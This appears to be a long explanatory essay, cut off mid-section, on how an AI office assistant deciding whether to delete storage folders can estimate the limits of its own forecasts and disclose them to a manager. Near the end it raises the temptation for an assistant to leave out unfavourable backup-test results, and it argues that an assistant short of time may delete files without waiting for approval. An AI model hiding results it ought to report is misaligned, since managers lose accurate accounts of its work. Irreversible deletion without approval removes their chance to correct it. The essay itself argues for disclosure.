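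Detecting unfamiliar cases also has mathematical limits. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when a detector can learn to recognise unfamiliar cases from familiar ones alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's error gets ever closer to the lowest achievable as it sees more familiar examples, whatever unfamiliar cases it meets within a given range. If the range includes everything, detection is not learnable, because familiar and unfamiliar cases may overlap. Detection can be unlearnable even when they never overlap. In that setting, standard fully connected neural networks can learn it only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector to work everywhere.

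A finite set of examples leaves gaps. A detector that accepts everything near its examples fails if the gaps contain unfamiliar cases, and one that rejects everything it has not seen fails if they contain only ordinary cases. The examples can't show which kind of case the gaps contain. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) points out that detecting unfamiliar cases can be viewed as learning from positive examples alone. This is like learning which folders are safe to delete by seeing only safe deletions.

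Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved a conjecture from Fang's work. They showed that a lack of overlap is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the detector may use any rule and there is no fixed limit on the number of examples. But they also proved that detection becomes learnable under extra assumptions, such as a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar cases. Their method accepts a new case only if it would be familiar in every situation that could have produced the examples. The distance assumption may explain why detectors often do well on benchmarks, where the unfamiliar images usually look quite different. The assumption may not hold for a folder that the company must keep for a lawsuit, since that folder need not look different from the others.

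### Disagreement between models

The manager could also ask a second model and treat any disagreement as a warning. Agreement is reassuring only if the two models tend to make different mistakes.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open-weight models judge true and false statements. After the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to answer yes, up to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different developers' families helped very little. When the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the average correlation between errors fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the judgements.

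The formula for the recycle bin and the backup failing together shows why. If each model accepts 10% of false statements, both accept 4.2% of them when the correlation is 0.36, and 3.3% when it is 0.26. A more accurate second model may therefore help more than a less similar one. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. On one benchmark, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

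Agreement among several copies of one model is even weaker evidence that a forecast is right. The cyclone researchers ran 255 forecasts of Hurricane Lee on the five models trained without strong storms, varying the starting conditions. All 255 showed the hurricane weakening at first. The forecasts agreed because the same examples were missing from the training data of all five models.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to check whether two models share a mistake without knowing the correct answers. Each model is shown two opposite claims, such as "somebody uses this folder" and "nobody uses this folder", one at a time. If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the check misses the mistake. They also trained a detector to identify shared mistakes. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kinds of statement it had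 been trained on, but only about 0.65 on unfamiliar kinds.

### Prediction errors as events unfold

Comparing forecasts with results can expose a mistake that the model cannot represent. In the coin example, the 60% hypothesis predicts about 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of about 15. The actual count of 506 is about six standard deviations away, far enough to cast doubt on that hypothesis. The forecaster missed this because it only compared the two hypotheses with each other, and the 40% hypothesis fit slightly worse.

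The assistant could delete folders in small batches and stop if something happened that it had not forecast. This works well for errors that show up at once, such as a smaller saving than it predicted. Harm to other people may take much longer to appear. Suppose the assistant deletes 100 folders, including ten that somebody opens once a year, each on a random date independent of the others. The chance that nobody misses any of the ten in the first week is (358/365)¹⁰, or about 82%, so a week without problems is weak evidence that the deletions were harmless.

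An assistant sometimes also can't interpret a change without asking someone. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) constructs two situations that produce identical unlabelled data, one where normal cases have gradually changed and another where abnormal cases have joined unchanged normal ones. No procedure that uses only the unlabelled data can respond differently to the two. If the assistant notices more folders with unusual patterns of access, it may be seeing a harmless change in how people work or a new kind of folder that it doesn't understand, and the people who use the folders can tell it which.

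### Conformal prediction and exchangeable cases

Conformal prediction uses a record of past errors to produce a range that is guaranteed to contain the true value at least a chosen percentage of the time, even if the forecasting model is misspecified. Suppose the assistant has forecast the savings from 99 earlier clean-ups that played no part in its training. To get a range that contains the true saving at least 90% of the time, it takes the 90th smallest error. If that error is $40 and the assistant forecasts a saving of $300 from the next clean-up, it reports a range of $260 to $340.

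In general, for n past cases and a tolerated failure rate α, the method takes the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee is

P(the true value lies in the range) ≥ 1 − α.

It works because, if the new clean-up is like the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. The error therefore has at least a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. This holds however the assistant made its forecasts, but a poor model has larger errors and so gets a wider range.

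The argument requires the past and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of the results. If the first 99 clean-ups were all in marketing and the next is in finance, this condition fails and the guarantee may not hold. A change in storage prices would also break the condition. It might also fail if the assistant proposes only the clean-ups with the highest forecast savings, because those forecasts are more likely to be overestimates. Conformal prediction therefore protects against a wrong model only in familiar conditions.

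The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. If 95% of clean-ups involve ordinary folders and 5% involve finance, the ranges could be right 94.7% of the time for ordinary folders and never for finance, and the overall rate would still be 90%.

The lower the tolerated failure rate, the more past cases the method requires. A rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999. With fewer, the method can guarantee only an unlimited range, because the error used to set the limit would rank beyond the largest one on record. An assistant that has seen 99 clean-ups and reports a 1 in 10,000 risk must be basing that figure on something other than its record, usually a chain of reasoning.

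### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a very small risk estimate has to include the chance that its own argument is flawed. If a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is really the probability on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the bad outcome and A the proposition that the argument is sound. Then

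P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose the assistant says there is a 1 in 10,000 risk that the company will permanently lose data it needs. This assumes that the backups exist. If there is a 2% chance that they don't, and a 30% risk of loss in that case, the total is

0.0001 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006098,

or about 0.61%. This is some 60 times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the assumption is false. A more careful calculation of the original risk would hardly matter. Even if it fell to one in a million, the total would still be 0.60%.

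The correction can reverse a decision. Suppose the deletion saves $300 and losing the data would cost $100,000. The expected loss is $10 with the stated figure but about $610 with the corrected one, so the manager should not delete the folder until somebody has tested the backups. If a successful test restore reduced the 2% to 0.1%, the total risk would fall to 0.04% and the expected loss to about $40, so the deletion would be worthwhile again.

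The correction is mainly useful when the stated risk is tiny and the loss would be large. If the assistant had said 10%, the same doubts about the backups would have raised the figure only to 10.4%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to a physicist's statement that the probability of a particle collider creating a dangerous black hole was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Any realistic chance of a flaw in the argument is far greater than that.

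Ord and his co-authors divide the possible flaws into three groups: the background theory may not apply, the model of the particular case may be wrong, or the calculations may contain a mistake. The missing backups are a flaw of the second kind. Calculation mistakes can be very simple. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

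If a forecast gives a moderate risk, a flaw in it could equally well mean that the true risk is higher or lower than stated. But if the stated risk is 1 in 10,000, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher.

A more serious objection is that the 2% comes from the same fallible assistant. If the assistant is wrong about the company, its estimate of the chance that it is wrong may be off too. Correcting for that would take another estimate, and so on without end. Ord and colleagues accept that no argument can fully allow for its own flaws, since that would take a higher-level argument.

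They answer this by looking at how often similar work has turned out to be wrong. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. The rate of serious flaws is probably higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff make dose errors with about 1–2% of the drugs they give to patients, even though they have every reason to be careful. In one sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, and audits have found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use. None of these rates applies to an AI assistant's claims about backups, but they make it hard to defend putting the chance of a mistake at one in a million.

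Records of test restores would be more relevant. If one of the last 50 had failed, the assistant would have a 2% failure rate that did not come from its own reasoning. A standard 95% interval for one failure in 50 runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%, so the total risk of loss could be from about 0.025% to 3.2%. Even the lower end is two and a half times the stated risk.

Someone still has to decide whether past restores resemble this one, so it is usually better to restore a file from the finance folder itself. A second backup would also help if no single fault could disable both.

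## Consequences the system has not thought of

A test restore can show whether the backups work, but the assistant will run one only if it has thought about backups. It may never have thought about a lawsuit. If a court has ordered the company to keep its records, deleting the folder could bring a heavy penalty. The forecast would still omit that penalty even if the assistant improved its estimates of the other outcomes.

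Failing to think of a consequence is a case of unawareness. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count people as aware of a possibility only if they could consider it in the present decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. On this definition, people can be unaware of things they have no concept of, as the first factory owners were of global warming, and of familiar things that have slipped their minds.

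If a language model failed to think of the lawsuit, that would almost certainly be a lapse, since its training text includes many accounts of courts ordering companies to preserve records. In *On Algebra Relativisation*, de Canson argues for a narrower definition that excludes lapses, because people making a decision should consider every relevant possibility available to them. The broad definition suits the storage case better, since the company pays the same penalty whether the assistant lacked the idea of a court order or overlooked it. But the cause affects the remedy, because further reflection may bring back something the model learned in training but can't supply a fact about the company that the model never had.

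### Unawareness and low probability

If an assistant gives a lawsuit a 1% probability, it can multiply that probability by the size of the penalty, raise it if a lawyer's letter arrives, and mention the risk to the manager. It can't do any of this if it hasn't thought of a lawsuit.

Unawareness also differs from a probability of zero. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if there is a lawsuit and another pays $100 if there isn't. Someone certain there will be no lawsuit would pay nothing for the first ticket and up to $100 for the second. In *Predicting the Unpredictable Under Subjective Expected Utility* (2022), Schipper describes earlier work that defines a person as unaware of an event when neither the event nor its opposite affects what the person chooses. Nobody can test for this by offering the tickets, because the offer would make the person think of lawsuits. A manager who asks the assistant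 "Did you consider a lawsuit?" has the same problem, since the assistant is considering one by the time it answers.

### Surprises that a forecaster can expect

The assistant cannot give an example of a consequence it has not thought of. Once it writes "there might be a lawsuit", the lawsuit is something it has thought of but not checked. It may still be able to disclose that it is likely to have missed something, because people, as Steele and Stefánsson point out, learn to recognise the situations in which they tend to be surprised. For example, someone going to a film festival may expect to discover a new genre without being able to say which.

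They suggest novelty and complexity as signs that surprises are likely. In the 1920s, Australians released a moth to eat an invasive cactus. It worked, but some other species introduced there to control pests turned out badly. Given that history, people can expect a newly introduced species to have effects beyond those they can list. In the storage case, the assistant has reason to expect surprises if this is the company's first clean-up of finance folders or if several departments share the files.

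### How probabilities change when a new possibility appears

A forecaster who expects surprises can add a line to the forecast for "something else". Philosophers call this the catch-all, the proposition that something not on the forecaster's list will happen.

If a list of possibilities has no catch-all such as "something else", awareness can grow in two ways. Expansion adds a possibility that is incompatible with everything on the list. Refinement splits an existing possibility into finer ones, for example when the assistant realises that "the project is over" could mean that the client has paid or that the client still owes money. If the list has a catch-all, a new possibility is always a refinement, because it splits off from the catch-all.

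Suppose the assistant is trying to explain why nobody has opened the folder, and only one explanation can be right. It then thinks of a court order and gives it a 10% probability. The table shows how the other probabilities might change with and without a catch-all.

| Explanation | No catch-all, before | No catch-all, after | Catch-all, before | Catch-all, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project is over | 60% | 54% | 48% | 48% |
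| Staff use another copy | 30% | 27% | 24% | 24% |
| Accountants use it once a year | 10% | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| The company must keep it for a court | not listed | 10% | not listed | 10% |
| Something else | not listed | not listed | 20% | 10% |

Without a catch-all, the new explanation has to take its 10% from the old ones. Here each gives up a tenth of its probability, so the first remains twice as likely as the second. This follows a rule that Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derived from assumptions about how people choose. If A and B are possibilities that cannot both be true, P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it, then

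P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B).

Ordinary Bayesian learning rules out possibilities and raises the probabilities of the remaining ones in proportion. Reverse Bayesianism adds a possibility and lowers the probabilities of the old ones in proportion, so the forecaster can keep using what it has already learned about them. But the rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get.

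### Objections to the ratio condition

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule cannot hold in general. One of their examples, from the philosopher Anna Mahtani, concerns a fair British ten-pence coin. Someone who thinks the tails side always shows a lion gives heads and the lion 50% each, then realises that some coins show Stonehenge instead. If Stonehenge gets 10%, the rule requires heads and the lion to fall to 45% each, because it keeps the ratio between them the same. But the coin is fair, so heads should stay at 50% and the lion should fall to 40%.

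A new possibility can also change the meaning of evidence the forecaster already has. In another of their examples, someone sees their partner enter a friend's house and suspects an affair, until another friend suggests the two may be planning a surprise party. An affair then becomes less likely relative to an innocent friendship. Similarly, if somebody made the storage folder read-only last year, the assistant may have taken this as a sign that the project was over rather than paused. Once it considers that lawyers also lock folders to preserve evidence, the lock is a weaker sign that the project is over, and the ratio between the probabilities of "over" and "paused" should change.

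A defender could reply that in these cases the person first becomes aware of a possibility, which leaves the ratios unchanged, and then learns something, which changes them. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) develops a rule with these two steps. In its example, a patient gives three diseases, A, B and C, probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A doctor then explains that C has two variants and that tests have ruled one of them out. The patient first divides C's 1/4 equally between the variants, then removes the excluded one and scales up the rest, which gives 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A is still twice as likely as B, but now four times as likely as C. The rule requires ratios to stay the same only between possibilities that the evidence leaves wholly intact.

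Steele and Stefánsson think a separate learning step is artificial in their own examples, because nobody supplies any information beyond the new idea. They conclude that the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities should stay fixed only when the new possibility has no bearing on which of them is more likely. So if somebody mentions a court order that the assistant had not considered, the assistant should reconsider its other estimates, not only scale them down.

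### Whether a catch-all can have a probability

Ordinary Bayesian theory assumes a fixed set of possibilities, so it needs a catch-all for those the forecaster cannot yet name. Critics reply that nobody has a principled way to assign a probability to a proposition whose content is unknown. Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that people can grasp the idea of every possibility they have not listed. They allow a more modest "subjective catch-all", which covers a broad class of suspected omissions, but only for people who suspect they have left something out.

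De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024) defends the ordinary theory. A person receives a wrapped book and can think of only two genres, novels and poetry. If the giver loves experimental literature, the person has good reason to think that the book is something else. So a person can have evidence about how likely the catch-all "something else" is without knowing what it contains. Named possibilities may be even harder to assess, since the same person might have no idea whether a novel is more likely than poetry. When the person thinks of short stories, "something else" splits into "short stories" and "something else still".

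De Canson also argues that leaving out the catch-all has an absurd consequence. The listed probabilities then add up to 100%, so people should be willing to bet their lives that one of the listed possibilities is true, merely because they can't name another. De Canson thinks the catch-all belongs in the model unless the person believes nothing else is possible.

The two sides disagree mainly about people who do not suspect they have missed any consequences. An office assistant and its developers have good reason to suspect they have, so both theories support including a line for "something else" in its forecast. Choosing a number for that line is harder. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to people who expect to discover unknown consequences, but the extended theory represents such people's beliefs and doesn't supply a figure for a particular company.

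### Estimating how often something new will happen

A forecaster can sometimes estimate how often unknown unknowns occur without being able to say what they are. Schipper gives the example of a research funder, who can't name the next invention but can judge how likely it is to be truly new.

Suppose the company has reports of 50 incidents from earlier clean-ups, sorted into 20 kinds. Two kinds occurred 13 times each, six occurred twice and twelve occurred once. A forecaster who relied only on these frequencies would give a new kind zero probability. The Good-Turing estimate of that probability is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of incidents. Here that is 12/50, or about a 24% chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method while working on the German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, according to *Optimal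 discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012).

To see why it works, imagine removing each incident from the record in turn and checking whether the other 49 include one of the same kind. For 12 of the 50 incidents, they do not, so a forecaster who knew only about the other 49 would have been surprised 12 times out of 50.

The mathematical argument is similar. If a kind of incident has probability p, the chance of seeing it exactly once in n incidents is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n and adding up over all kinds gives

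Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is the chance that an incident will be of a kind that did not appear among the n − 1 before it. On average, then, the estimate is exactly right for a forecaster with 49 past incidents, and very slightly too high for one with 50.

A single estimate can still be inaccurate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case mean squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, where n is the number of incidents. For 50 incidents, that is a typical error of about 11 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 15% or 35% rather than 24%. Halving the error would take 200 incidents.

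Like conformal prediction, the method works only if past and future cases are alike. It assumes that incidents are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution, as *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) explains. Even when these assumptions hold, the error can remain large relative to a small true value, however many incidents are recorded. The estimate would be zero if no kind had occurred exactly once, but 50 incidents cannot show that a new kind is impossible. The original paper, *The population frequencies of species* (Good, 1953), notes that the results apply better when more kinds have been seen exactly once.

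The answer also depends on how broadly someone defines each kind of incident. Nearly all incidents are new if every lost spreadsheet is its own kind, but hardly any are if "lost data" is a single kind. Sorting incidents by the precaution that would have prevented them is reasonable, because a new kind is then one that the company's existing precautions might miss.

Schipper analyses a family of rules that make the forecaster's assumptions explicit. After T incidents of k different kinds, the probability that the next is new is

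(αk + θ) / (T + θ).

A larger θ means the forecaster expected more novelty from the start, and a larger α (which must be below 1) means past novelty is a stronger sign of more to come. With 50 incidents of 20 kinds and θ = 1, the probability that the next incident is of a new kind is about 2% if α is zero but 22% if α is 0.5. The forecaster therefore can't rely on the record alone, and must also judge whether new kinds of trouble will keep appearing at a similar rate. Schipper shows that these rules satisfy reverse Bayesianism. The ratio condition fits this setting because a new kind of incident has no bearing on which of two old kinds is more common.

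### Using the estimate in a decision

The 24% is the chance that an incident, if one occurs, will be of a new kind. If one deletion in ten leads to an incident, a given deletion has a 2.4% chance of causing a new kind of incident. The estimate does not indicate how bad the incident would be.

Many analyses leave out unforeseen events. Bordley (1993), in *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities for Modelling Unforeseen Events*, points out that this assumes such events would be equally good or bad whichever option the decision-maker chose. That is often false when the decision is whether to delete a folder, since an unforeseen need for the folder does harm only if the folder is gone. Keeping the folder can also have unforeseen effects, such as breaching a privacy law that requires the company to erase old personal data. Bordley suggests valuing an unforeseen event by averaging the values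 of the foreseen events it most resembles.

In the earlier example, deletion saved $300, and a 10% chance of a $2,000 loss left the company $100 ahead on average. This still holds if new kinds of incident cost $2,000, as the familiar ones do. Deletion stops being worthwhile once the new kinds cost more than about $6,200 on average. The manager can't know that average, but can judge whether a court's penalty for destroying evidence might be large enough to push it past that point.

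The possibility of unforeseen consequences can by itself be reason enough to change a decision. Steele and Stefánsson discuss proposals to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A government could prefer to go ahead in every scenario it can describe, yet reasonably decide against it because it may have missed some.

### Base rates of surprise

An assistant with no record of its own forecasts might look at how often careful forecasters in other fields later found consequences they had not listed. Drug regulation is a useful example because companies test new drugs for years before approval, and regulators record problems found afterwards.

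Downing and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. The drugs had 123 safety events by February 2017, according to a report by Fricker for the cancer news site ecancer. These were 61 boxed warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. An estimated 30.8% of the drugs had a safety event within ten years of approval, and the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

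A third of drugs is a high rate after so much testing, but it is only a rough measure of how often harms were unforeseen. Some of the warnings may concern harms that doctors had suspected but could not confirm before approval. Other harms may still be undiscovered.

The rate also depends on what counts as a surprise. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69.2%. That figure includes additions to the label's "warnings and precautions" section, which affected 33 of the drugs. Only six received new boxed warnings, four had safety communications and two left the market for safety reasons. Under the narrower definition used for the 222 drugs, at most 12 of the 52, or 23%, would count, so the higher figure doesn't show that faster approval led to more surprises. An older study cited in *From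 preclinical promise to regulatory reality* counted only boxed warnings and withdrawals, and estimated a 20% probability of either over 25 years.

These figures show that a long and expensive search for harms can still miss serious ones, so an assistant that has searched for ten minutes has no grounds for putting the chance of an unforeseen effect at zero. They don't measure that chance for a particular action, such as deleting a folder.

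Good-Turing estimates how often an incident will be new to the company's records, but the assistant may have thought of a court order even if the company has never had one. A more relevant rate is the share of incidents the assistant did not foresee. The company could measure this by having the assistant list possible problems before each clean-up, keeping the lists, and later counting the incidents missing from them. If nine of 50 incidents were missing, that would suggest the assistant will fail to foresee about 18% of incidents in similar clean-ups.

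### Ways to find missing possibilities

The most direct method is to ask people who know different things. The assistant has not thought of the lawsuit, but the company's lawyer knows about it. If the assistant asks "Do you use this folder?", the lawyer can truthfully say no. Asking "What could go wrong if this folder disappeared?" is more likely to bring up the court order. But the assistant has to think of asking the lawyer, and colleagues who work closely together may all overlook the same thing.

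The Good-Turing estimate can help the assistant decide when to stop asking. Suppose six employees mention 20 concerns between them, counting repeats, and eight of those concerns are each mentioned by only one person. The estimated chance that the next concern mentioned will be new is 8/20, or 40%, so it is too early to stop. This is only a rough guide, because employees are not random draws from a fixed population. If the assistant has asked only the marketing department, a low estimate means that marketing has few new concerns left, but the lawyer may still have one.

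Another method, often called a premortem, is to imagine that the plan has already failed and explain why. The assistant might begin with "It is next June, and the deletion has turned out to be a disaster" and then write down what caused it. This changes the task from judging whether the plan is safe to searching for causes of failure. It could help a language model recall things it knows but has not applied, such as the fact that courts order companies to preserve records, but it can't reveal whether this company is being sued. Chen and Chen found that agents' imagined results mostly restated their existing beliefs, which is another reason not to rely on a premortem alone. Each cause it produces still needs checking.

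Small trials can reveal effects that nobody imagined. If the assistant makes the folder inaccessible for a month and this breaks a payroll program, people will complain even if nobody knew that the program used the folder. But trials tend to miss rare and delayed effects. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals have fewer than 1,000 patients and last six months or less, according to The Hospitalist, a news site for hospital doctors. A trial of 1,000 patients has about an 82% chance of missing a side effect that affects one patient in 5,000.

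In the storage case, a month-long trial would probably miss a yearly accounting job, for the same reason as the 90-day log search. It would probably also miss the court order, since nobody may need the evidence until the case is tried. Hiding one folder may not bother the staff, even if deleting a hundred would make them stop trusting the shared drive.

These methods can add possibilities to the list, but none can show that the list is complete. As with the log search, a method may find nothing new only because it cannot detect what is missing, so it helps to use several different methods.

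### What the assistant can truthfully say

The assistant can truthfully tell the manager that it found no other effects of the deletion, but not that there will be none. It can also describe its search, which might have included asking finance and the lawyers what could go wrong and hiding the folder for a month. If it has only thought about the question for a few seconds, it should say so.

If the company has suitable records, the assistant can add a number: "Judging by 50 incidents in similar clean-ups, roughly a quarter of future incidents will be of a kind we have not seen before. I can't say what they will be or how much they will cost." It should also mention any important difference between those clean-ups and this one, since the number depends on their similarity.

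Without such records, an exact percentage would be misleading. The assistant could still say that surprises are more likely than usual because this is the first time the company has deleted finance files. That gives the manager more information than "there may be unforeseen consequences", which is true of every deletion.

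## Whether an AI should disclose its ignorance

An assistant that can describe the gaps in its forecast doesn't necessarily owe the manager that description. The manager asked for a lower storage bill and may not want to read about untested backups. The case for disclosing the gaps anyway has four premises:

1. Approval guides an action only as far as the principal understands what the action may do.
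2. Ignorance can change which action is best.
3. The principal cannot work out from the assistant's silence what the assistant does not know.
4. Telling the principal costs less than it is likely to gain.

If all four premises hold for a particular gap, the assistant should mention the gap before acting. Most people who object to disclosure deny one of these premises, and in some cases they are right.

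### What the manager approves

Suppose the manager approves a deletion believing that the company has working backups and can reverse it. If there are no backups, the deletion is permanent, and the manager never agreed to that. Companies ask for human approval partly to catch an AI system's mistakes, but a manager can't catch a mistaken assumption without seeing it.

Medicine has a similar rule. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a US federal appeals court reasoned that patients can't make a real choice about surgery unless they know the options and the risks. It held that a doctor must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. A patient has a stronger claim over their own body than a manager has over a folder, but the reasoning about choice applies to both.

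One objection is that the manager accepted some ignorance by delegating the job, just as people hire plumbers so that they don't have to think about pipes. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, accepts part of this point. It notes that asking for confirmation at every step would often be impractical and that constant requests "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". Instead, it has the user and the assistant agree in advance on a scope, which covers the sub-goals the assistant may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable and when the assistant must stop and ask.

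An instruction can remove the duty to disclose if its scope is clear enough. If a manager tells an AI assistant, "Delete anything nobody has opened for two years, and don't worry about losses under $1,000", the assistant does not need to report its doubts about deleting a $50 template.

But a manager who delegates a task doesn't thereby accept a danger they don't know about. If they believe that the backups work, they haven't accepted the chance that the backups don't. Broad delegation may be a sign of unawareness. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) mentions a model by Lei and Zhao in which principals who are unaware of more contingencies delegate a large set of projects. The manager may have given the assistant broad authority only because nothing seemed likely to go wrong. The manager also can't accept a loss on behalf of the accountants,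 who didn't delegate anything.

### When ignorance changes the best choice

Suppose the clean-up covers the finance department's whole archive. Deleting it would save $5,000. Copying it to long-term storage first would reduce the saving to $4,500 but prevent any permanent loss of data. A permanent loss would cost the company $1,000,000.

| Chance of permanent loss | Expected result of deleting at once | Result of archiving first |
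|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | gain of $4,900 | gain of $4,500 |
| 0.05% | gain of $4,500 | gain of $4,500 |
| 0.61% | loss of about $1,100 | gain of $4,500 |

The assistant forecasts a risk of 0.01%, so deleting at once looks better by $400. If it allows for a 2% chance that the backups don't exist, the risk rises to 0.61% and archiving is better by about $5,600. The result changes because the assistant has included its own ignorance in the calculation, not because it has learned anything new about the company.

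The manager can decide whether to archive the data without knowing exactly how doubtful the backups are. If the company would have a 30% chance of losing the data without backups, as in the earlier calculation, archiving becomes the better choice once the chance that the backups are missing exceeds about 1 in 750, and few people would claim the chance is that low for backups nobody has tested.

The manager doesn't need to resolve the doubt either. If a successful test restore cut the chance of missing backups to 0.1%, deleting at once would be worth about $4,600, or $100 more than archiving, so the test is worth slightly less than $100. If it would take an engineer half a day, the manager should skip it and archive the files. The disclosure would have led to a better decision even though nobody knew whether the backups work.

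Every action has unknown effects, so a general warning about unforeseen consequences is trivial. This common objection limits the duty of disclosure to ignorance that could change the decision, but does not remove it. If losing the data would cost $50,000 instead of $1,000,000, a 0.61% risk would mean an expected loss of about $305, and deleting at once would still be better by $195. The backups would be just as uncertain, but that uncertainty would no longer affect the choice. The American court similarly required doctors to disclose only significant risks.

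This limit requires the assistant to judge what could change the manager's mind, and it may not know enough to do that. For example, it might not know whether the archive is worth $50,000 or $1,000,000, and the manager can probably find that out more easily. If an action is irreversible and the assistant can't set an upper limit on the damage, it should lean towards mentioning the doubt.

The duty also can't cover particular consequences the assistant has never thought of, such as the lawsuit. At most, the assistant must warn that its list is probably incomplete, if it has reason to think so.

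Another objection is that an assistant would never finish anything if it had to report its ignorance before every action. But disclosing a doubt is different from refusing to act, and the manager can read the doubt and approve the deletion anyway. Doing nothing also has consequences. In this example, it gives up the $4,500 that archiving would save, and keeping the files may have unknown effects of its own.

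The worry is more serious when time is short. Suppose the storage will be full in an hour, the payroll system will then fail at a cost of $20,000, and there is no time to make an archive. If there is an even chance that the manager won't reply in time, waiting has an expected cost of $10,000, compared with about $6,100 for deleting at once. The assistant then no longer has a duty to disclose before acting. It should delete the files it has most reason to think the company can recover or do without, then immediately tell the manager what it assumed, because somebody may still be able to rescue the data.

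### What the manager can infer from silence

A shrewd manager might not need the assistant to disclose that it hasn't tested the backups. The manager could reason that the assistant would have mentioned a test if it had run one. Economists call the general form of this argument unravelling, and it goes back to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981.

*Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) explains voluntary disclosure with restaurant hygiene grades from A to F. A restaurant with an A will put the grade in its window, so customers can conclude that a restaurant with no grade on display did not get an A. A restaurant with a B doesn't want customers to wonder whether it got an F, so it displays its grade too. The same reasoning applies to C and so on down the scale, until only the restaurants with an F have no reason to display their grade. Economists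 have used this argument to claim that companies will disclose many kinds of financial information without regulation.

The argument depends on the strong assumptions that disclosure is free and truthful and that customers know every restaurant has a grade. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops if the audience thinks the sender may have no information.

To see why, suppose assistants test the backups in a fraction p of cases, and that a test gives a reliability score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely. An assistant that wants approval can show its score, but an assistant without a score can't prove that it has none. Let x be the score that the manager assumes when the assistant is silent. Assistants with a score above x will show it. The silent ones are those with no score, whose backups average ½, and those hiding a score below x, whose backups average x/2. The manager's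 assumption is correct on average if

x = [ (1 − p)/2 + px²/2 ] / [ (1 − p) + px ],

which gives

x = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

If assistants test the backups three times in four, x is one third, and half of all assistants stay silent. Half of the silent ones never ran a test, and the other half are hiding scores that average one sixth. The manager's estimate of one third is right on average for the silent assistants, but too low for those that never tested and too high for those hiding a score. x falls to zero only as p approaches 1, which is the original unravelling result.

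In Dye's setting, silence is hard to interpret because the sender may be ignorant. A complete log of the assistant's actions could help by showing whether the assistant ran a test. An assistant that ran no test could then prove that it had no result, and silence would again suggest bad news. But this works only for a manager who knows that backups can be tested.

A manager who has never thought of testing backups can't draw any conclusion from the assistant's failure to mention a test. Halpern and Piermont make this point about customers who have never heard of hygiene grades and so don't notice when a window lacks one. In the storage case, a manager who has never thought about court orders won't notice that the assistant didn't mention them.

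Suspecting that something is missing helps the manager only a little. In Halpern and Piermont's model, people who realise that they may be unaware of something reason with "shadow propositions", placeholders for ideas they don't have. A manager with such a placeholder may feel uneasy about a permanent deletion but won't know what to ask. Even people aware of all the relevant possibilities may fail to make the inference. Halpern and Piermont cite a growing number of experiments in which people often reason badly about hypothetical events, such as what somebody would have disclosed.

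Disclosing a result can also mislead an inexperienced audience. If customers assume that a posted grade comes from a pass-or-fail inspection, a restaurant with a B may hide it, even though a B is better than average. An assistant that restored 97 of 100 test files might expect a manager who knows nothing about backups to treat three failures as a disaster, whether or not that result is unusual. This gives the assistant a reason to explain what the result means, but it could also tempt the assistant to leave the result out.

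### Whether self-interest leads to disclosure

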